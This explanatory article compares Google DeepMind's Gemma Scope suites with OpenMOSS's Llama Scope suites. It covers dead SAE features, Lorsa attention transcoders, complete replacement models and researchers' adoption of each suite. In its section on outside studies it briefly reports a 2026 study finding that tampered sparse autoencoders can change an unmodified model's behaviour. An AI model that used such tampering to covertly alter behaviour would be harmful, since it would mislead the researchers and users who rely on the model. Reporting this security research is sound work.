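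The difference was larger when measured by the effect on the model's predictions. At a middle layer, keeping only the top 39% of the attention output's dimensions recovered over 99% of the loss caused by deleting that output entirely. MLP outputs and the residual stream needed more than 95% of their dimensions for the same recovery. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

Wang and colleagues then counted dead features in Llama Scope's published SAEs, defining a feature as dead if it never fired in 10 million tokens. The sites with the lowest effective rank, which were the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers, had the most dead features. Training starts from random directions spread over all 4,096 dimensions, so part of each direction points where the activations hardly vary.

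The researchers also changed the starting point, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation that this mismatch causes dead features. Their method, Active Subspace Initialization, projects the random starting directions onto the dimensions in which the activations vary most. Training can then move them elsewhere. This reduced the number of dead features and improved reconstruction in three runs with different random seeds. In SAEs with a million features trained on Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1% when the team combined the new initialization with SparseAdam, a variant of the usual training algorithm designed for sparse updates.

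OpenMOSS had earlier suspected that attention outputs contain too few features to fill a wide SAE. The improved reconstruction counts against this, because reviving dead features should have helped little if it were true.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the low rank to the final projection **W**ₒ, which compresses the head outputs further. Llama Scope trains its attention SAEs on activations after this projection, while both Gemma Scope suites use activations before it, so Gemma Scope's attention SAEs should be less affected by the low rank. Counting the dead features in Gemma Scope's wide attention SAEs would test this.

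### Lorsa: a transcoder for attention

An active feature in an attention SAE shows what an attention layer output, but the SAE computes the feature from that output, after attention has mixed information from many tokens. A researcher can split the feature's value among the heads, but one head may have several unrelated functions, and several heads may share a function. OpenMOSS calls this attention superposition. To address it, the team introduced low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) in April 2025. Lorsa imitates a whole attention layer, as a transcoder imitates an MLP.

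A Lorsa layer has thousands of very small attention heads, of which only *K* are active on a token. Each head reads one number from every earlier token and writes along one direction. In the notation of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), the output of head *h* at position *i* is

$$z_i^h\,\mathbf{w}_o^h,\qquad z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,v_j^h .$$

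Here *A* is the weight the head gives to token *j*, *v* is the number it reads there, and **w**ₒ is the direction it writes. If a head gave weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens and read the values 5, 1 and 0, its strength would be 3.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.7, almost all of it from the first token. An attention SAE could have a feature with the same direction and strength, but its encoder wouldn't show which token was responsible.

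Selecting which tokens a Lorsa head attends to seems to need more than one dimension, so groups of heads share the computation of the weights *A*.

In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features and better for discovering circuits, according to the published abstract of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. The researchers found a large family of arithmetic heads and a new type of head that continues repeated patterns of characters, whereas the known type works on whole tokens. In a toy transformer, they replaced attention and MLPs together and obtained clean circuits.

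### Complete Replacement Models and Llama Scope 2

The team already planned to replace every part of a model's computation before Llama Scope. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, May 2024) used SAEs and transcoders to make the MLPs strictly linear, along with the part of attention that determines what information moves between tokens. The method did not cover the part of attention that determines which tokens attend to which.

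In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced Complete Replacement Models (CRMs), which replace each attention layer with a Lorsa layer and each MLP with a transcoder. Llama Scope 2 supplies these components for Qwen3-1.7B. The Lorsa layers on Neuronpedia each have 16,384 heads, with 64 active per token. The transcoder in OpenMOSS's loading example has 16,384 features, with 128 active. A complete replacement needs one Lorsa layer and one transcoder for each of the model's 28 layers. At these sizes, the suite's basic set would contain about 0.9 million heads and features in total, compared with 21 million features in Llama Scope.

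Users can generate attribution graphs with both kinds of component on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Lorsa heads have descriptions and example passages, like other features. One head in the last layer, which Neuronpedia labels "say 'replace'", most strongly promotes the Chinese word for "replace", followed by English words such as "replacement" and "substitution".

The graphs also help to explain why a head looks where it does, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe. A head compares the current token with each earlier one and computes a score for the pair. If both activations are sums of features, then, leaving out normalisation and the tokens' positions, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

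$$\text{score}=\sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\,M_{ab},$$

where *f* and *g* are feature strengths on the two tokens and *M* comes from the weights. Suppose the current token has one feature at strength 2 and another at 1, and the earlier token has one feature at 3. If the two values of *M* are 0.5 and −0.1, the first pair contributes 3 and the second −0.3. The first pair is then the main reason the head attends to that token. Neuronpedia lists the pairs and the individual features that contribute most.

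Neither OpenMOSS's software documentation nor Neuronpedia's release page gives accuracy figures for Llama Scope 2. The most important missing figure is how often the fully replaced model predicts the same next token as Qwen3-1.7B. Good results from MLP transcoders alone wouldn't be enough to infer this rate, because replacing attention as well adds a second source of error at every layer.

### What each suite can trace

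Gemma Scope 2 still uses ordinary SAEs for attention, and its attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given. For example, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token of a question about Texas, but it can't show why the model attended to "Dallas". Llama Scope 2 can address why a model attends to a particular token, though only on one small model.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope 2 |
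|---|---|---|
| Models | five sizes of Gemma 3, base and instruction-tuned | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Attention | SAEs on the head outputs | Lorsa |
| MLPs | SAEs, transcoders, and CLTs for the two smallest models | transcoders |
| Features that span layers | crosscoders and CLTs | none listed |
| Choice of sparsity | two or three levels per width | *K* of 64 for Lorsa and 128 for the listed transcoder |

Including attention makes the graph larger. With 64 active heads and 128 active transcoder features in each of 28 layers, a CRM has 5,376 active units per token, or almost 54,000 for a ten-token prompt. Gemma Scope 2's denser CLTs have about 1,500 active features for the same prompt, if their L0 of 150 counts all layers together, as DeepMind's description of the training suggests. Tracing software removes nodes with little influence, but it has far more nodes to process in a CRM.

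A fixed *K* at every layer may also waste some of these units, since some layers need more features than others on a given token. When *Cross-Layer TopK* let layers share a budget of 360 features per token, the fraction of influence that avoided error nodes was 0.04 higher than with a fixed count per layer. That test used CLTs, so the gain for Llama Scope 2's transcoders could differ.

The second suites also differ more than the first in the questions they suit. Gemma Scope 2 is the obvious choice for studying refusals or other behaviour that appears only in conversation. OpenMOSS's nearest equivalent is a separate set of SAEs for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That set came before the work on complete replacement and has no Lorsa layers.

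## Which suite have outside researchers built on, and why?

Outside researchers seem to have built mostly on Gemma Scope, but the evidence is a handful of studies, not a full count. Five outside studies used SAEs from one of DeepMind's suites, and only one of the five also used Llama Scope. Gemma Scope came out almost three months earlier and offers a choice of sparsity levels, which at least one of these studies needed. Researchers have mostly used Llama Scope to check results on a second model.

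### What Hugging Face shows

Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for these files, so the simplest measure of use is unavailable. A November 2025 copy of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository of residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, has no download figure. Neither does a December 2024 copy of Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXM-8x*, which holds Llama Scope's narrower MLP SAEs.

Hugging Face does count likes, which registered users give to a page.

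| Page | Likes | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, residual-stream SAEs for the 2B model | 14 | September 2025 |
| Llama Scope, front page | 26 | June 2026 |
| Gemma Scope 2, front page | 70 | March 2026 |

These numbers are weak evidence of which suite people use more. The Llama Scope page is the front page for a whole suite, while the first Gemma Scope page is one of nine repositories of weights, and the counts were taken nine months apart. Google also has far more followers on the site, with about 45,100 in March 2026 compared with 865 for OpenMOSS that June.

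Hugging Face also lists eight models that cite the Gemma Scope paper and one that cites the Llama Scope paper. Most of these are probably the teams' own uploads, since DeepMind split its SAEs across nine repositories and OpenMOSS made one landing page. Citations in papers are also an imprecise measure of outside use, because many papers cite a suite as background without running any of its SAEs.

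### Studies that ran the SAEs

Four of the five outside studies ran SAEs from the first Gemma Scope and none from Llama Scope. One of the four, by Paulo and colleagues, doesn't name the suite, but it was almost certainly Gemma Scope. The fifth, *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues at Humboldt-Universität in Berlin, 2026), ran SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models. It found that a tampered SAE can change the behaviour of an otherwise unmodified language model.

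| Study | Suites it ran | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues (2024) | Gemma Scope, 2B | general features stop firing on cases that specific features cover |
| Paulo and colleagues (2024) | Gemma Scope, 9B | SAE features are easier to explain than neurons |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | Gemma Scope, 2B and 9B | prompting steers better than SAE features |
| Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) | Gemma Scope, 9B | well-chosen features steer much better than AxBench's |
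| Ahlers and colleagues | Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope | tampered SAEs are a security risk |

All five studies examine SAEs themselves, so they aren't a random sample of the research that uses SAEs. Researchers who use SAEs to study something else, such as how a model handles arithmetic, may choose differently. Five studies are also far too few to show whether researchers in one country prefer one suite.

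Kantamneni and colleagues used both suites in their study of probing, but the study isn't fully independent because two of Gemma Scope's authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, took part. According to ML Anthology's list of Nanda's publications, both also co-wrote *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025), a conference paper on hallucination.

In announcing its second Gemma Scope suite, Google DeepMind credits the first with enabling research on hallucination, on finding hidden knowledge in a model, and on training safer models. The announcement doesn't separate outside research from work that involved the first suite's own authors, so it is evidence that the suite was useful, but not of how widely others adopted it.

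Outside work has also affected what DeepMind built next. According to the same announcement, Matryoshka training fixes certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope, probably including the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found.

### The head start

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. The *Llama Scope* paper appeared on 27 October, and OpenMOSS announced the suite two days later.

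Chanin and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2024, and Paulo and colleagues posted theirs in mid-October. Neither group could have used Llama Scope in its experiments, because OpenMOSS released it later that month. Paulo and colleagues used EleutherAI's own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Llama Scope covers.

The head start can't directly explain the two later studies that used only Gemma Scope, since Llama Scope was available by then, but it may have had an indirect effect. Jørgensen and Hansen were revisiting a question from AxBench, and using the same suite let them compare their scores with AxBench's. Researchers who follow up a result often have this reason to keep the original model and SAEs, so a suite with an early lead can keep it.

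Teaching can also keep researchers using Gemma Scope. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, used the 2024 Gemma Scope models in its course material. In December 2025, Google DeepMind said the course would move to Gemma Scope 2. Someone who learned to use SAEs on this course would already know how to load DeepMind's but would have to learn OpenMOSS's conventions separately.

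### Choice of sparsity and size of model

The study by Chanin and colleagues is the clearest example of work that depended on Gemma Scope's design, because they compared SAEs with different L0 values on the same layers. With Llama Scope, they would have had to train the extra SAEs themselves.

For users who only want a reasonable SAE, choosing a sparsity level is an extra decision. Google therefore recommends a "canonical" SAE for each layer and width, the one whose average L0 is closest to 100. Users can load it by specifying only the layer and width.

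This default complicates comparisons between the suites. A canonical Gemma Scope SAE has roughly twice as many active features per token (L0) as a Llama Scope SAE, which has about 50. If a researcher loads the default from each suite and a feature detects its concept more reliably in Gemma, the cause could be the higher L0 rather than the language model. Choosing the Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 closest to 50 would remove most of the difference in L0.

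Gemma Scope also has the advantage of covering a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Its roughly 2.6 billion parameters take up 5.2 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, while those of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 16 gigabytes. DeepMind's tutorials run in Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser. The free version usually provides a graphics processor with about 16 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for Gemma 2 2B and several SAEs, but Llama-3.1-8B would fill the memory before the user loaded any SAEs, unless they compressed the model further.

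Model size may have mattered to students and groups with little hardware, but it doesn't explain every study's choice of suite. Paulo et al. and Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma 2 9B, which needs more memory than Llama-3.1-8B.

### Software and documentation

Many researchers load SAEs through SAELens, an open-source Python library. Its list of available SAEs included canonical Gemma Scope SAEs by 22 October 2024, five days before the *Llama Scope* paper appeared. SAELens later added Llama Scope, and OpenMOSS links to its entries in SAELens version 5.4.1.

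The SAELens developers did some work to add Gemma Scope to their library, so users didn't have to handle the details themselves. A changelog copied by the software-security service Safety CLI lists a better loader for Gemma 2, the addition of canonical SAEs, and a fix for "hook z", the library's name for the attention head outputs on which DeepMind trained its attention SAEs.

SAELens now includes both suites, so its basic support no longer favours either one, but the first example a new user sees still uses Gemma Scope. In an April 2026 copy of Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation, the quick-start code loads the canonical SAE with 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

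The repositories' instructions differed more. Google's page for the 2B residual-stream SAEs has an explanation of the file names, code that loads an SAE in a few lines, and a person to contact. It also has a warning that some SAEs appear twice and that there are small labelling errors. In December 2024, the repository of Llama Scope's narrower MLP SAEs had no description. OpenMOSS put its explanation of the naming scheme and a link to a notebook with loading code on the suite's front page, so someone who arrived at the MLP repository from a search engine would have had to find that page first.

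### Feature descriptions on Neuronpedia

AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so in practice the experiment depended on those descriptions. Gemma Scope had them early because Neuronpedia built the suite's interactive demo.

Neuronpedia now hosts Llama Scope too. Its *Llama Scope* page lets visitors search the residual-stream SAEs at every layer, either by words in the feature descriptions or by entering text to see which features fire. The site has pages for features from both SAE widths. GPT-4o-mini described one feature in the wide SAE at layer 15 as "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". Neuronpedia shows no score for that description, so a user would have to check it against the examples.

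The examples for that SAE come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. With 131,072 features and an L0 of 50, the average feature would fire about 1,200 times. That is usually enough to see a pattern, but a feature that fires a hundred times less often would have only about a dozen examples. A feature that fires only after several hundred tokens would have none, because the prompts are too short, although OpenMOSS trained the SAEs on texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

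Researchers who need more can produce their own examples. OpenMOSS's training library includes a web interface for viewing features, but users have to run the analysis and set up a database for the results.

Neuronpedia also matters for circuit tracing, because people need feature descriptions to read the graphs. When Google DeepMind released its second suite, it said Neuronpedia would soon let users generate attribution graphs with the new transcoders. Neuronpedia offers the same kind of tool for Llama Scope 2. None of the five outside studies traced circuits with Llama Scope's original transcoders, although the transcoders' coverage should make them attractive for this.

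### Licences and the TopK label

Licences probably don't explain the difference in use. Gemma Scope's Creative Commons licence and Llama Scope's Apache 2.0 licence both allow people to use, modify and redistribute the SAEs, including commercially, as long as they keep the required credits and notices.

A misleading label may have done more to put people off. On its front page, OpenMOSS describes the suite as "256 improved TopK SAEs", although the published versions use a threshold instead. AxBench's code can't handle TopK SAEs, so a researcher who relied on the label would have ruled out the suite unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they considered Llama Scope.

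### Other SAEs for Llama models

Researchers studying Llama models have alternatives to Llama Scope. EleutherAI has published TopK SAEs for the earlier Llama 3 8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025.

| | Llama Scope | Goodfire, 8B | Goodfire, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Layers | all 32 | 19 | 50 |
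| L0 | about 50 | 91 | 121 |
| Released | October 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 |

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) describes an earlier SAE for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, built for a different purpose. Goodfire wanted features that would let people steer a chatbot, so it trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. It also tried ordinary web text and a non-chat model, which produced interesting features that didn't transfer as well to chat.

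Goodfire suspects that many features with a strong effect on a chatbot's behaviour occur on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. An SAE that never saw those tokens in training couldn't have learned such features. Llama Scope's training text had no conversations, so this reasoning favours Goodfire's SAEs for chat. But Goodfire gives only an overall impression from its comparison, without figures, and it didn't test Llama Scope.

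A broader mixture of conversations and web text gave more varied features, but many more of them were dead or fired very rarely. Even the interpretable ones seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire tentatively suggests that each feature gets fewer training examples when the text is more varied, and that a feature becomes interpretable before it becomes good enough to steer with. If so, developers can't get features suited to every use from a fixed amount of training just by mixing the data.

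For that earlier SAE, Goodfire also chose the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. It was concerned that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have some features that fire very often, and didn't want to delay its first release to investigate.

The older design may have caused the "echo" features that Goodfire often found, which fire on similar text. Under an L1 penalty, two copies of a feature at strength 0.5 receive the same penalty as one at strength 1, so training doesn't favour the single feature. Strengthening one feature was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but because of the echoes, preventing it often meant turning down several.

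The training of both Llama Scope and Gemma Scope discourages such copies because it limits the number of active features instead of their total strength. Someone who wants to suppress a concept may therefore find fewer copies in these suites, though nobody seems to have counted them.

Goodfire's SAEs also cover only one layer of each model. Some features in its first SAE had almost no effect when people changed them, although similar-looking features worked well. Goodfire suggests that a feature may be spread over several layers, so an SAE at one layer would capture only part of it. Llama Scope has SAEs at every layer, so researchers could test this by finding matching features in neighbouring layers and changing them together.

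Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the company's SAEs on steering tasks such as talking like a pirate. It doesn't give the scores, so they can't be compared with results for other SAEs. Goodfire's coverage of the 70B model is the stronger reason to choose its SAEs, since that model is almost nine times as large as the one Llama Scope covers.

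Researchers who work on Llama are probably split among these alternatives, while those who work on Gemma 2 have had one obvious choice. Llama Scope 2 also has an alternative, because Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B too, although Qwen-Scope doesn't replace the model's attention layers.

### Reasons to choose Llama Scope

Both studies that ran Llama Scope also ran SAEs from DeepMind. Kantamneni and colleagues used Llama Scope less than Gemma Scope, but it helped them show that their negative result wasn't limited to Gemma Scope.

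The two suites differ in the language model, the training text and how the SAEs learned which features to activate. Finding the same result in both is therefore strong evidence that it is general, but when the results disagree, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

Researchers may have chosen Llama Scope because Llama models are popular, though none of these studies states this reason. A group that already has experiments, fine-tuned models or datasets for Llama-3.1-8B can add Llama Scope without starting again on Gemma. Goodfire gives a related reason for its own choice, saying it wanted to provide SAEs for "leading open models".

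Llama Scope is also easier to extend. DeepMind published Mishax, the tool it used to read activations from Gemma 2, and a tutorial that implements JumpReLU training, but not the full code it used to train Gemma Scope. OpenMOSS published its training library, which now also supports crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders and activation rules such as BatchTopK. Researchers can therefore test whether a newer design improves on a particular Llama Scope SAE by training both with the same software.
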